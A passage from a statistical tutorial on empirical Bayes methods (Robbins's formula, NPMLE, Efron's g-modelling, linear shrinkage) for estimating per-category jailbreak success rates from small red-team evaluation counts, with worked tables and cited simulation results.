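Noise in the counts is a more serious difficulty for Robbins's formula than the loss of an attempt. Suppose the beta prior fitted by moments were the true one and the analyst knew f_9 and f_10 exactly. If one fixed attempt were deleted from each category, the formula would reduce the squared error of the raw rates by 7.5%, half of the 15% possible with all ten attempts. Averaging each category's estimate over its ten possible deletions would recover nearly all of the difference.

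### Making the estimates rise with the count

A true posterior mean never falls as the number of successes rises, whatever the prior. Robbins's estimates often break this rule, and enforcing it removes much of the noise. The usual technique is isotonic regression, which replaces neighbouring estimates that are out of order with their weighted average and repeats this until all the estimates are in order. In the simulation by Brown and colleagues, isotonic regression alone reduced the total error from 4,335 to 301. Smoothing the counts before the regression reduced it to 30.

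*Empirical Bayes via ERM and Rademacher complexities* (Jana, Polyanskiy and colleagues, 2023) replaces the ratio of counts with a search over all non-decreasing rules for the one with the smallest estimated squared error. In a simulation with 10,000 Poisson counts, this rule's extra error over the ideal estimate was 0.004, against 0.0125 for Robbins's formula. The paper lists versions for several other distributions, but not for the binomial. With one attempt set aside, a close equivalent is to regress the set-aside attempts, scored 0 or 1, on the number of successes among the rest, requiring that the fitted values never fall as that number rises. On the running example, this gives the same answer as isotonic regression weighted by the number of categories.

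The corrected estimates are 4.8% for no successes in nine, 14% for one to three, 50% for four or five, 70% for six or seven and 90% for eight or nine. The correction removes the absurd values, but each of the last three estimates comes from a single category and equals that category's raw rate. The correction therefore provides no shrinkage where the counts are sparse, which in this example is among the most vulnerable categories.

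### Smoothing the counts

Efron (2014), in *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation*, introduced the terms *f-modelling* for methods that model the distribution of the observations, f, and *g-modelling* for those that model the prior. Robbins's formula is f-modelling without smoothing, since it uses the observed frequencies directly. To smooth them, Efron uses Poisson regression to fit a curve with few parameters, then applies Bayes' rule to the fitted values. The regression treats the number of units at each count as a Poisson variable and models the logarithm of its mean as a smooth function of the count.

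For the running example, a quadratic curve is about as much as twenty categories can support:

log(expected number of categories with x successes) = a + bx + cx².

Under the maximum likelihood fit, the expected number of categories is 1.0 with four successes and 0.7 with five, while the table has none with four and one with five. Applying the same deletion rule to the smoothed f_10 gives f_9. The next table gives each method's estimates averaged over the possible deletions, so that they again apply to categories with ten attempts. Its last column repeats the beta prior fitted by maximum likelihood.

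| Successes out of 10 | Robbins | Robbins, made non-decreasing | Smoothed counts | Beta prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 13.0% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 14.0% | 17.2% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 14.0% | 24.7% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.4% | 44.2% |
| 7 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 81.9% | 76.7% |

The smoothed estimates are all within about five percentage points of the beta ones and needed no assumption about the prior. They do depend on the choice of curve, and using a straight line instead of the quadratic lowers the estimate for nine successes from 82% to 76%. Smoothing therefore replaces an assumption about the true rates with one about the counts, which is at least easier to check against the data. A smooth curve may also describe a distribution of counts that no prior could produce.

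### The matrix form and why inverting it amplifies noise

Robbins's formula covers posterior means for a few families of distributions. To extend f-modelling to other questions, Efron restricts the true rates to a list of candidates t_1, …, t_m with prior weights g_1, …, g_m. Let P be the matrix whose entry in row x and column j is the probability of x successes when the true rate is t_j. The distribution of counts is then

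f = Pg.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior average of any quantity as a ratio of two weighted sums of the g_j. If P has linearly independent columns, the analyst can recover the prior as g = Af, where A = (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀ, and substitute this into both sums. The result is a ratio of weighted sums of the entries of f, with weights that depend only on P, the count x and the quantity of interest. The analyst then replaces f with the observed frequencies, raw or smoothed.

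Multiplying by P blurs the prior, because categories with true rates of 40% and 50% often produce the same counts. Very different priors can therefore lead to nearly identical distributions of counts. Inverting P undoes the blurring but magnifies errors in the frequencies. With ten attempts and candidate rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, P is a square matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.00036. Multiplying by P shrinks one pattern of alternating positive and negative weights in the prior by this factor, so inversion multiplies an error with the same pattern in the frequencies by about 2,800.

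In the running example, applying the inverse to the raw frequencies gives a prior with about 2,000 categories at a true rate of 50% and about −1,700 at 40%, although there are only 20 categories.

Efron limits the damage by discarding the patterns that P shrinks most, which introduces some bias. In his example with normally distributed errors, the standard deviation of the estimated posterior mean stayed near 2.7 or 2.8 whether he kept 6 patterns or 21. For the posterior probability that the true value is zero or less, the standard deviation rose from 0.1 with 6 patterns to more than 31,000 with 21. Estimating a category's average success rate by f-modelling is therefore much safer than estimating the probability that its rate exceeds some threshold. With one attempt set aside, the posterior mean needs no inversion, because its numerator uses one entry of f_10 and its denominator uses two.

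### Griffin and Krutchkoff's linear estimator

In 1971 Griffin and Krutchkoff proposed a simpler way around the missing attempt. They noted that for some distributions no empirical Bayes estimate converges to the posterior mean, however much past data accumulates. The binomial with a fixed number of attempts is such a case, because f_11 stays out of reach. They therefore looked for the best estimate that is a straight-line function of the observation. It depends only on the prior's first two moments, which for n attempts are

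E[θ] = Σ x f(x) / n and E[θ²] = Σ x(x − 1) f(x) / [n(n − 1)].

Both sums use the whole table of counts, so empty cells don't cause problems and every attempt contributes. The method needs at least two attempts per category. In Griffin and Krutchkoff's simulations with binomial data, the method's average error was substantially smaller than the raw rate's.

The best straight line is the weighted average derived earlier, and for the running example it gives the same figures as the beta prior fitted by moments. An analyst can therefore defend those figures as the best linear estimates without assuming that the true rates follow a beta distribution. Restricting the estimates to a straight line still makes them less accurate when the prior has two separate groups, as in the example with 1,000 categories.

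### Many units of equal size

F-modelling works best when there are thousands of units and the goal is to estimate posterior means. Efron's main example is a study of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer, where each gene has one approximately normal measurement of the difference between the groups. F-modelling and g-modelling gave nearly the same posterior means, but the f-modelling estimates had noticeably smaller standard errors for genes with the most extreme measurements. The largest observed value, 5.29, shrank to 4.09.

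Red-team evaluations rarely have so many categories. The MLCommons benchmark conveniently has 24 seed prompts for every hazard, but with only eleven hazards and 25 possible counts (0 to 24), at least fourteen counts must go unobserved for any one model.

Unequal category sizes add a further problem because three successes in four attempts can't be counted together with three in fourteen, so each size needs its own table of counts. In the evaluation of computer-use agents described earlier, the seven categories contain between 2 and 14 cases, and no more than two categories have the same size. Cutting every category to two cases would allow a common table but discard 36 of the 50 cases. Robbins's formula would then set aside one of the two remaining cases in each category and estimate success rates as if each category had a single case.

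Nguyen and colleagues describe a smoothed estimator for unequal sizes that Martz and Lian published in 1974. It performed reasonably well when there were many experiments with many trials in each, but an evaluation with seven small categories has too few of both.

Unequal category sizes are much easier to handle if the analyst estimates the prior itself. One prior can serve categories of every size because each category's count enters the likelihood with its own number of attempts. Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, note that binomial models adapt easily to varying numbers of trials. They also prefer this approach because posterior means calculated from an actual prior always rise with the count, so they need no separate correction.

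## Estimating the prior without fixing its shape

Fitting a beta distribution to estimate the prior fixes its shape in advance. Robbins's formula avoids that assumption but doesn't estimate the prior itself. Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimates the prior without assuming a shape, by choosing from all possible priors the one that makes the observed counts most probable. Efron's g-modelling restricts the choice to smooth curves with a few parameters.

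### The most likely prior

Under a prior G, the probability of category i's count is the binomial probability averaged over the prior:

f_i(G) = ∫ Bin(x_i; n_i, θ) dG(θ).

If the prior puts weights g_j on a list of rates t_j, the integral is the sum Σ_j g_j · Bin(x_i; n_i, t_j). The nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate, or NPMLE, is the distribution G on the range from 0 to 1 that maximizes

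ℓ(G) = Σ_i log f_i(G).

Fitting a beta prior by maximum likelihood maximizes the same sum, but only over α and β, so the NPMLE always fits the counts at least as well as the beta.

Robbins proposed the method in a 1950 abstract. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that, under certain conditions, the estimate converges to the true prior as data accumulate. According to Koenker and Gu, nobody could compute it in practice until 1978, when Laird applied the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general method for models with unobserved quantities. In 2014 Koenker and Mizera showed that standard convex optimization software computes the estimate far faster than EM.

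The problem is convex because each f_i is linear in the prior. If an analyst mixes two priors in equal parts, each f_i is the average of its values under the two priors. The logarithm is concave, so the log-likelihood of the mixture is at least the average of the two log-likelihoods. A search that only moves uphill therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

An unrestricted prior is most useful when the true prior is far from a beta distribution. In the earlier example with 800 categories at 5% and 200 at 50%, using a beta prior reduced the squared error by 21%, while using the true prior reduced it by 61%. If the counts in that example fell exactly in their expected proportions, the NPMLE would equal the true prior, with one spike at 5% and another at 50%.

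### Computing the NPMLE on a grid

Software restricts the true rates to a fixed grid of candidates t_1, …, t_m and searches for the best weights. Feng and Dicker (2016), in *Approximate Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood for Mixture Models*, explain that the grid should be fixed because this keeps the problem convex. Adjusting the locations of a few spikes as well as their weights leaves fewer numbers to find but loses convexity. A finer grid brings the answer closer to the exact NPMLE, and a few hundred points are typical.

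The EM algorithm starts with positive weights on every grid point and repeats one update:

new g_j = (1/K) Σ_i [ g_j · Bin(x_i; n_i, t_j) / Σ_k g_k · Bin(x_i; n_i, t_k) ].

The expression in square brackets is the posterior probability that category i has the rate t_j. Each new weight is the average of these probabilities over all K categories, and no update lowers the likelihood. In the running example, equal starting weights on a fine grid give a prior with a mean of 23.8% after one update, the same as the average estimate under a uniform prior. Further updates bring the mean down to the overall rate of 18.5%.

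EM is easy to program but slow. *REBayes* (Koenker and Gu, 2024), a guide to their R package, reports a comparison of EM with a convex method on 200 normal observations and 300 grid points. The convex method took about one second and 15 steps, while EM had not reached the same accuracy after ten minutes and 100,000 steps. Either method is practical for an evaluation with only twenty categories, but an analyst who stops EM early will see broad humps where the true solution has spikes.

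A simple check shows whether a candidate prior is the best one. Suppose the analyst moves a small fraction ε of the prior's weight to the rate t. The log-likelihood then changes by about ε · [D(t) − K], where

D(t) = Σ_i Bin(x_i; n_i, t) / f_i.

At the maximum, no such move can increase the likelihood, so D(t) is at most K everywhere and equals K at every rate that has positive weight. The REBayes software uses this condition directly. It finds the positive numbers ν_i that maximize Σ_i log ν_i while keeping Σ_i ν_i · Bin(x_i; n_i, t) at or below K for every rate t on the grid. The solution is ν_i = 1/f_i, and the program recovers the weights from these values.

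### Why the estimate is a few spikes

The same condition explains why the NPMLE puts all its weight on a few separate rates even when the true rates vary smoothly. With ten attempts in every category, D(t) is a polynomial of degree ten that can touch its ceiling K but never cross it. Such a polynomial can touch K at no more than six points between 0 and 1, counting both ends. The only exception is when a prior reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, in which case several priors can tie.

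The likelihood depends on the prior only through the probabilities of the distinct observations, so a prior with no more spikes than there are distinct observations can always reach the maximum likelihood. The running example has seven distinct counts, so it needs at most seven spikes.

Koenker and Gu illustrate the binomial case with an experiment on thumbtacks. Two people each flicked 16 different tacks nine times on each of ten surfaces, from rugs to bathroom floors, and recorded whether the tack landed point up. This gave 320 sets of nine flicks. The NPMLE for the chance of landing point up has three spikes, but the tacks varied considerably in shape and the surfaces in hardness, so there is little reason to believe there are exactly three kinds of tack. Similarly, three spikes in a red team's estimated prior need not mean there are three levels of vulnerability.

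Spikes in the estimated prior do little harm to posterior means, which average over the whole prior. In another of Koenker and Gu's examples, 1,000 normal observations came from a smooth, skewed prior, and the estimated prior put a weight above 0.001 on only 13 grid points. They call the result "quite terrible" as a picture of the prior's density. The posterior means still stayed close to the ideal ones except in the far right tail, where there were few observations.

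The spikes distort posterior probabilities more. If every spike in the estimated prior lies at 14% or 56%, the posterior probability of a true rate between 20% and 50% is zero for every category, even one whose posterior mean falls in that range. The posterior probability that a rate exceeds a threshold also jumps as the threshold passes a spike.

### The NPMLE for the running example

For the twenty categories with ten attempts each, the NPMLE has four spikes.

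| True success rate | Weight | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 5.6 |
| 14.4% | 57.2% | 11.4 |
| 56% | 7.4% | 1.5 |
| 81% | 7.5% | 1.5 |

The posterior means follow from Bayes' rule. The last column repeats the beta prior fitted by maximum likelihood.

| Successes out of 10 | Raw rate | NPMLE | Beta prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 11.7% |
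| 2 | 20% | 14.8% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 30% | 17.2% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 50% | 50.3% | 44.2% |
| 7 | 70% | 68.9% | 60.4% |
| 9 | 90% | 79.5% | 76.7% |

The estimates differ most for the two categories with three successes. Under the beta prior, their estimated rate is 28%. The NPMLE has no candidate rates between 14.4% and 56%, and a category with three successes in ten is far more likely to belong to the large group at 14.4%, so the estimate drops to 17%. Robbins's estimates, once made non-decreasing, had a similar jump from 14% to 50% in the same place.

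The NPMLE's estimates average exactly 18.5%, the same as the overall raw rate. This holds in general when categories are weighted by their number of attempts, because if the two averages differed, shifting the spikes slightly would raise the likelihood. The estimates therefore avoid the mismatch between detailed and overall figures that Chen and Lei warned about, except for small differences due to the grid.

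The twenty counts are about 2.4 times as probable under the four spikes as under the fitted beta. That is a small gain for a method that can fit any distribution, and it gives no good reason to believe that the gap between 14.4% and 56% is real.

The data also only weakly determine the locations of the spikes. In this example, D(t) is at most 20, and it stays above 19.9 for every rate from 0 to 20%. Moving one percent of the prior's weight to a rate of 5% or 10% would lower the log-likelihood by less than 0.001.

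The fitted prior only narrowly keeps its spike at exactly zero. When every category has the same number of attempts, the spike can stay there only if the prior predicts at least as many categories with one success as the evaluators observed. It predicts 4.07, and they observed 4. If one of the eight categories with no successes had had one, the lowest spike would have been above zero.

Threshold probabilities are even less reliable. For a category with one success, the NPMLE gives a probability of nearly 100% that the true rate exceeds 14%, but only 0.1% that it exceeds 15%. The beta prior gives 32% and 29%. The NPMLE probabilities change too much between these two thresholds to be a sound basis for a decision.

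Sometimes an isolated spike reflects a real feature of the data. Koenker and Gu analyse life insurance claims from 72 occupational groups in Norway. One group had about eight times the expected number of deaths, and another had about nine times. A smooth gamma prior, the usual choice for such counts, failed to pick out either group, while the NPMLE put a small spike near eight and gave both much higher estimated risks. For the other groups the two methods mostly agreed. An insurer that dismissed the two groups as outliers could lose money, and a red team that dismissed extreme categories could overlook the most vulnerable ones.

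### Efron's g-modelling

Efron's approach assumes that the prior is smooth. Efron (2016), in *Empirical Bayes deconvolution estimates*, argues that fully nonparametric estimates of a prior converge very slowly, but that a family with a few parameters can give useful estimates from moderate samples. The family is *log-linear*: the logarithm of the prior is a weighted sum of fixed curves. On a grid of rates t_1, …, t_m it is

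log g_j = Q_j α − φ(α), with φ(α) = log Σ_k exp(Q_k α).

Here α is the list of parameters to estimate and Q_j holds the heights of the fixed curves at the rate t_j. Subtracting φ(α) makes the weights add up to 1, and the exponential keeps them all positive.

The beta prior has the same form, with two curves, log θ and log(1 − θ), since the logarithm of its density is (α − 1) log θ + (β − 1) log(1 − θ) plus a constant. Efron usually takes the curves from a natural spline, which consists of cubic pieces joined smoothly at points called knots. The number of curves is the *degrees of freedom*, typically five to seven. More degrees of freedom let the prior have more bumps.

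To prevent the bumps from following noise, g-modelling maximizes a penalized log-likelihood,

Σ_i log f_i(α) − c₀ ‖α‖,

where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters and c₀ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the solution has a simple description: the average height of each curve under the fitted prior equals its average over the categories' posterior distributions. With a very strong penalty, α shrinks to zero and every grid rate gets the same weight.

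The penalty thus pulls the prior toward a flat one. On an evenly spaced grid from 1% to 99%, a flat prior has a mean of 50%, so the penalty pulls estimates upward for well-defended models. The log-likelihood grows with the number of categories while the penalty does not, so a value of c₀ that hardly matters with 844 units may matter a lot with twenty.

### Standard errors for the fitted prior

With only a few parameters, standard likelihood theory gives approximate standard errors. Let P be the matrix from f-modelling that turns a prior into a distribution of counts, f = Pg. Changing α changes the prior at the rate

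Q_α = [diag(g) − gg′] Q,

where diag(g) has the weights on its diagonal and a prime marks a transposed matrix. For K categories of equal size, the information about α is

I = K · Q_α′ P′ diag(1/f) P Q_α,

and the approximate covariance matrix of the estimated weights is

cov(ĝ) = Q_α I⁻¹ Q_α′.

If the sizes differ, each category contributes its own term to I.

A posterior mean E is a ratio of two weighted sums of the prior. Write v_j for the probability of the observed count at rate t_j, and u_j for t_j · v_j. Then E = u′g / v′g, and its approximate standard error is

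|E| · √( w′ cov(ĝ) w ), with w = u/(u′g) − v/(v′g).

This measures only the uncertainty that comes from estimating the prior. A category's true rate would still be uncertain if the prior were known.

These formulas describe random error, not the bias caused by the penalty or by a prior outside the chosen family. Narasimhan and Efron, in *Empirical Bayes Deconvolution*, tested them on simulated Poisson counts for 1,000 units. The standard errors were accurate, but a companion formula for the bias somewhat underestimated it.

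Cui and Hannig (2020), in *A fiducial approach to nonparametric deconvolution problem*, found much larger problems in binomial simulations. In one, 50 units had 20 attempts each, with true rates drawn from a bell-shaped beta distribution centred on 50%. They used g-modelling with five degrees of freedom and a penalty of 1 to estimate the share of units below various rates. The nominal 95% interval contained the true value 94% of the time for the share below 50%, but only 25% of the time for the share below 15%. When the true rates formed two separate groups, coverage for the share below 15% fell to 1%.

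The g-modelling intervals did much better for a prior that declines steadily from zero, with coverage between 95% and 100% for 200 units and 100 attempts each. Cui and Hannig suggest that g-modelling covers poorly when its parametric family does not contain the true prior. Their own nonparametric intervals covered the truth at least 95% of the time in all these simulations, but they were often longer. For the share below 50% in the first simulation, they averaged 0.43 in length, compared with 0.25 for g-modelling.

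### Lymph nodes in cancer surgery

Efron's binomial example has the same structure as a table of jailbreak results. Surgeons removed lymph nodes near the tumour from 844 patients with stomach cancer and tested the nodes for malignancy. Patient i had n_i nodes removed, of which x_i were malignant, and θ_i is the chance that a given node from that patient is malignant. n_i ranged from 1 to 69, and x_i was 0 for 322 patients.

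Narasimhan and Efron use a grid from 1% to 99% in steps of one percentage point, a spline with five degrees of freedom, and a penalty of 1. The fitted prior puts most of its weight on low rates. They then calculate posteriors for patients with very different amounts of evidence, such as 7 malignant nodes out of 32, 3 out of 6, and 17 out of 18.

To check the standard errors, they draw 844 new true rates from the fitted prior, simulate new counts with the original numbers of nodes, and refit the model. They repeat this 1,000 times. Red teams could use the same procedure with their own numbers of attempts to see how much the fitted prior varies by chance alone. The procedure would not reveal errors in the assumed shape, because every simulated dataset comes from a prior of that shape.

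The prior's shape is open to dispute even with 844 patients. Cui and Hannig point out that the fitted prior has two peaks, although the raw rates above zero are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Their own method gives a single peak.

Cui and Hannig also examine the patients with no malignant nodes, who make up 38% of the total. Treating the raw rates as true would put 38% of the prior at exactly zero, which they consider probably too high because a patient with few nodes removed could have none malignant by chance. The g-model cannot put any of the prior at zero because its grid starts at 1%.

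The lower end of the grid needs particular care for jailbreaks because, with the software's default knots and an evenly spaced grid, a single cubic piece covers everything from 1% to about 20%. Fifteen of the twenty raw rates in the running example are in or below this range. One remedy is to space the grid more finely near zero, as Narasimhan and Efron do in an example on Shakespeare's vocabulary, where the grid is even on a logarithmic scale. This also changes which prior counts as flat, and therefore which prior the penalty pulls the estimate toward.

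Another remedy is to add a column to Q that is 1 where the success rate is zero and 0 everywhere else. This gives the prior a separate spike for categories in which jailbreaks never succeed. Efron tried this on 5,000 simulated normal observations, with 90.3% of the true values at exactly zero. The estimated spike was 92.0%, but the rest of the estimated prior had two peaks that were not in the true distribution. He calculated that it would take on the order of 10,000 units to estimate a particular unit's probability of belonging to the spike with a standard error of about a tenth of that probability.

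### Tuning and accuracy

The "two towers" example in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (Efron, 2019) shows how much the tuning matters. Efron simulated 1,500 normal observations whose true values form two separate blocks. The raw observations have an average squared error of 1, which an analyst who knew the distribution of true values could reduce to 0.563. G-modelling with seven degrees of freedom reached 0.571 and f-modelling reached 0.581, so estimating the prior added less than half as much error with g-modelling as with f-modelling.

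Efron expects this extra error to be inversely proportional to the number of units, rising from 0.008 with 1,500 units to about 0.08 with 150. If the rule still held for twenty units, the extra error would be about 0.6, more than the saving of 0.44. Flexible priors of this kind are meant for evaluations with hundreds of categories.

Koenker and Gu (2019), in *Minimalist G-modelling*, repeated the two-towers experiment 500 times with different settings.

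| Method | Extra squared error |
|---|---|
| g-model, 5 degrees of freedom, penalty 1 | 0.0398 |
| g-model, 20 degrees of freedom, penalty 1 | 0.0113 |
| g-model, 5 degrees of freedom, penalty 0.1 | 0.0106 |
| g-model, 20 degrees of freedom, penalty 0.1 | 0.0081 |
| NPMLE | 0.0083 |

The first row uses the same settings as the surgery example, and its extra error is nearly five times the NPMLE's. The most flexible g-model matches the NPMLE, and it becomes the NPMLE as the degrees of freedom increase and the penalty vanishes. Koenker and Gu's main argument for the NPMLE is that it doesn't require choosing either setting.

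The NPMLE is at a disadvantage if the aim is to describe the prior itself. Koenker and Gu measured the area between the true and estimated cumulative distributions with 1,000 observations. For a smooth prior, the average error was 0.185 for g-modelling and 0.342 for the NPMLE. For a prior with two spikes, it was 0.409 for g-modelling and 0.156 for the NPMLE. Each method works better when the true prior has the kind of shape that method tends to produce, but an evaluator rarely knows the true shape in advance.

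### Smoothing the spikes

A compromise is to compute the NPMLE and then blur it by replacing each spike with a small hump of fixed width. When Koenker and Gu did this in the same simulations, the error fell to 0.180 for the smooth prior, about the same as g-modelling, and rose to 0.280 for the two-spike prior. The analyst must choose the width of the humps, and the observed data are less probable under the blurred prior than under the original spikes.

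Kim and Sen (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, build the smoothing into the model. For observations with normal errors of variance 1, they assume

X_i ~ N(θ_i, 1), θ_i ~ N(ξ_i, c²), ξ_i ~ H.

The true value θ_i is normally distributed around a centre ξ_i with standard deviation c, and the centres have an unrestricted distribution H. The program computes the NPMLE of H, which consists of spikes, so the estimated prior for θ_i is a weighted sum of bell curves, one centred at each spike. The problem is still convex because H enters the likelihood in the same way G did. Setting c to zero gives the ordinary NPMLE.

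If the true prior is smooth in this sense, the smooth NPMLE approaches it much faster than the ordinary NPMLE can be relied on to do. The ordinary NPMLE's error can shrink as slowly as a power of 1/log n, where n is the number of observations. Kim and Sen prove that the smooth version's error shrinks like a power of 1/n, and that its posterior distributions also converge at a rate that is a power of 1/n. The smooth version estimates posterior means as accurately as the ordinary NPMLE.

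The width c is harder to determine because a wide bell curve is a sum of narrower ones, so many pairs of c and H describe the same prior. Kim and Sen aim for the largest width that the prior allows and give two ways to estimate it. They also propose a test of whether H could be a single spike, in which case a plain normal prior is adequate. A similar test for success rates would help an analyst decide whether a beta prior is good enough.

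Kim and Sen's theory is for normal observations, but counts out of ten are far from normal when most are zero or one. A direct equivalent for success rates would replace the bell curves with narrow beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. The calculation would still be convex, but their guarantees would not automatically apply.

### Choosing among the three priors

| | Beta prior | NPMLE | g-model |
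|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed shape | Beta | None | Smooth, with a few parameters |
| Choices to make | None | Grid | Grid, curves, degrees of freedom, penalty |
| Typical result | One smooth curve | A few spikes | A smooth curve, possibly with several peaks |
| Near zero | Smooth, with no spike at zero | Can put a spike at exactly zero | Nothing below the lowest grid rate |
| Unequal n_i | Each category uses its own n_i | Each category uses its own n_i | Each category uses its own n_i |

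Unequal sizes do not favour any of the three, and all three assume that a category's size is unrelated to its true rate.

With around twenty categories, the beta prior is the sensible default, because there is hardly enough data to support more than two parameters. The NPMLE is still worth computing as a check, since it needs almost no tuning. A large gap between its estimate for a category and the beta prior's, like the one for three successes in ten, means that the estimate depends on the assumed shape. G-modelling becomes attractive with several hundred categories, when an analyst wants a smooth prior and has time to try different settings.

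The choice of prior matters most for success rates near zero. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts in every category of the running example. Under the fitted beta prior, at least one attempt would succeed in about 94% of categories. Under the NPMLE the figure is 72%, because it assigns a true rate of exactly zero to the other 28%.

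## What a few attempts can reveal about the prior

In the running example, the fitted beta prior gives a best-of-1000 rate of 94% and the NPMLE gives 72%, although both come from the same twenty counts. Such disagreement is possible for two reasons. First, ten attempts per category are too few to identify the prior. Priors of different shapes can produce exactly the same distribution of counts, and testing more categories would not tell them apart. Second, having only twenty categories leaves sampling error. The observed frequencies are a noisy estimate of that distribution, and some of this noise would remain even with thousands of attempts in every category.

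### One attempt per category

Suppose evaluators make one attempt in each of many categories, and 20% of the attempts succeed. Every category might have a true rate of 20%, or a fifth of the categories might have a rate of 100% and the rest 0%. Both priors predict a success in 20% of categories, so evaluators cannot distinguish them, however many categories they test this way.

If the prior makes all the rates equal, a category with a success should get an estimate of 20%, as under complete pooling, but if it makes every rate either 0% or 100%, the category should keep its raw rate of 100%.

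*Consistent Empirical Bayes estimation of the mean of a mixing distribution* (Greenshtein, 2024) gives a similar example, with one attempt per rate and half of the attempts succeeding. A prior with every rate at 50% maximizes the likelihood, and so does one with half of the rates at 25% and half at 75%. After a success, the posterior mean is 50% under the first prior and 62.5% under the second. Greenshtein concludes that nonparametric empirical Bayes is useless for estimating individual rates in this case. Both priors average 50%, so the overall rate is still safe to report.

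Benchmarks that send each harmful request once cannot show how success rates vary between requests. If the overall rate is 20%, the best-of-10 rate could be 89% if every request has the same chance of success, or 20% if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do.

### Which moments the counts determine

Write M_k for the k-th moment of the prior, the average of θ^k across categories. It is the probability that k attempts in a randomly chosen category would all succeed. Under any prior, the probability of x successes in n attempts is

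f_n(x) = C(n, x) · E[θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x)].

The probability of k successes in n attempts is the average of C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) over the prior. Expanding this expression gives powers of θ no higher than n, so any two priors with the same first n moments produce the same distribution of counts.

The counts also determine each of those moments. A category with x successes contains C(x, k) sets of k attempts that all succeeded, out of C(n, k) possible sets. Averaging this ratio gives

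M_k = Σ_x [C(x, k) / C(n, k)] · f_n(x), for k = 1, …, n.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) applies the same ratio to observed counts to estimate each moment without bias. Even with unlimited categories, n attempts per category would thus reveal only the first n moments of the prior. Koenker and Gu put the number at n + 1, which is the same result if one counts the zeroth moment, which always equals 1.

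The posterior mean needs one moment more:

E[θ | x, n] = E[θ^(x+1) (1 − θ)^(n−x)] / E[θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x)].

The counts determine the denominator of the posterior mean. The numerator contains M_(n+1) with a coefficient of 1 or −1, so the posterior mean depends on this unknown moment for every count x. Robbins's formula has the same problem, because it requires the distribution of counts in n + 1 attempts.

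### Two attempts per category

Suppose that, with two attempts in each of very many categories, 70% have no successes, 20% have one and 10% have two. The first two moments are then 0.2 and 0.1. At least two quite different priors fit these counts perfectly:

- Prior A has 60% of categories at a true rate of 0% and 40% at 50%.
- Prior B has 91.4% of categories at 12.5% and 8.6% at 100%.

The table gives the posterior means under both, and under the beta prior with the same two moments (α = 1/3, β = 4/3).

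| Successes out of 2 | Share of categories | Raw rate | Prior A | Prior B | Beta prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 36.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | 50% | 87.5% | 63.6% |

After two successes, the posterior mean is M₃ / M₂, and no prior that fits the counts can take it outside the range from 50% to 87.5%. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of an average product is at most the product of the average squares. Applied to θ^(1/2) and θ^(3/2), it gives

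M₂² ≤ M₁ · M₃, so M₃ ≥ 0.1² / 0.2 = 0.05.

Applied to (1 − θ)^(1/2) and θ(1 − θ)^(1/2), it gives

(M₁ − M₂)² ≤ (1 − M₁)(M₂ − M₃), so M₃ ≤ 0.1 − 0.1² / 0.8 = 0.0875.

Dividing by M₂ = 0.1 gives the two limits. Prior A attains the lower limit and prior B the upper one. M₃ is also the only unknown in the posterior means after zero and one success, so A and B give the extremes of those means too.

The beta prior's estimate of 64%, rather than some other value in this range, comes from the analyst's assumption of a beta shape. The data fit 50% and 87.5% equally well.

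Priors A and B both fit perfectly, but guessing the wrong shape gives worse estimates than not shrinking at all. If B is true and the analyst uses the posterior means from A, the typical error is 23.1 percentage points, compared with 22.4 for the raw rates. If A is true and the analyst uses B, the typical error is 25.6 points.

### Why linear shrinkage needs only two attempts

Griffin and Krutchkoff's straight-line estimate avoids this problem because it depends only on the prior's mean and variance, and two attempts per category are enough to identify both. In the example, the true rates have a variance of 0.06 and the raw rates have a variance of 0.11, so the weight on the raw rate is 0.545. The resulting estimates equal those in the beta column.

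This rule's typical error is 16.5 points whether prior A or prior B is true. Morris's result about the beta prior implies that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error across all priors with this mean and variance. An analyst with two or three attempts per category therefore has a good reason to use linear shrinkage, whatever the prior's true shape.

With one attempt per category, the counts determine only M₁, so even the weight on the raw rate is unknown. Chen and Lei's method has the same limit, though it takes a different approach. It sets the amount of shrinkage using an unbiased estimate of the squared error, which requires at least two attempts.

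### How the range narrows with more attempts

If two priors have the same first n moments, any polynomial of degree n has the same average under both. Subtracting such a polynomial from θ^(n+1) therefore leaves the difference between their next moments unchanged. The best choice, which comes from Chebyshev's polynomials, keeps the remainder within 4^(−n)/2 of zero for all rates between 0 and 1. M_(n+1) can thus differ by at most 4^(−n) between the two priors, and the posterior mean by at most

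C(n, x) / [4^n · f_n(x)].

For five successes in ten attempts, a count that might occur in 5% of categories, this is half a percentage point.

The next table shows the exact ranges for an unlimited number of categories when the true prior is the beta distribution from the last example. That distribution is close to the one fitted to the running example by the method of moments.

| Attempts per category | Posterior mean after all attempts succeed: beta prior | Range over all priors that fit | Widest range for any count |
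|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% to 100% | 80 points |
| 2 | 63.6% | 50% to 87.5% | 37.5 points |
| 3 | 71.4% | 65.6% to 79.2% | 23.9 points |
| 5 | 80.0% | 79.3% to 80.8% | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0.3 points |

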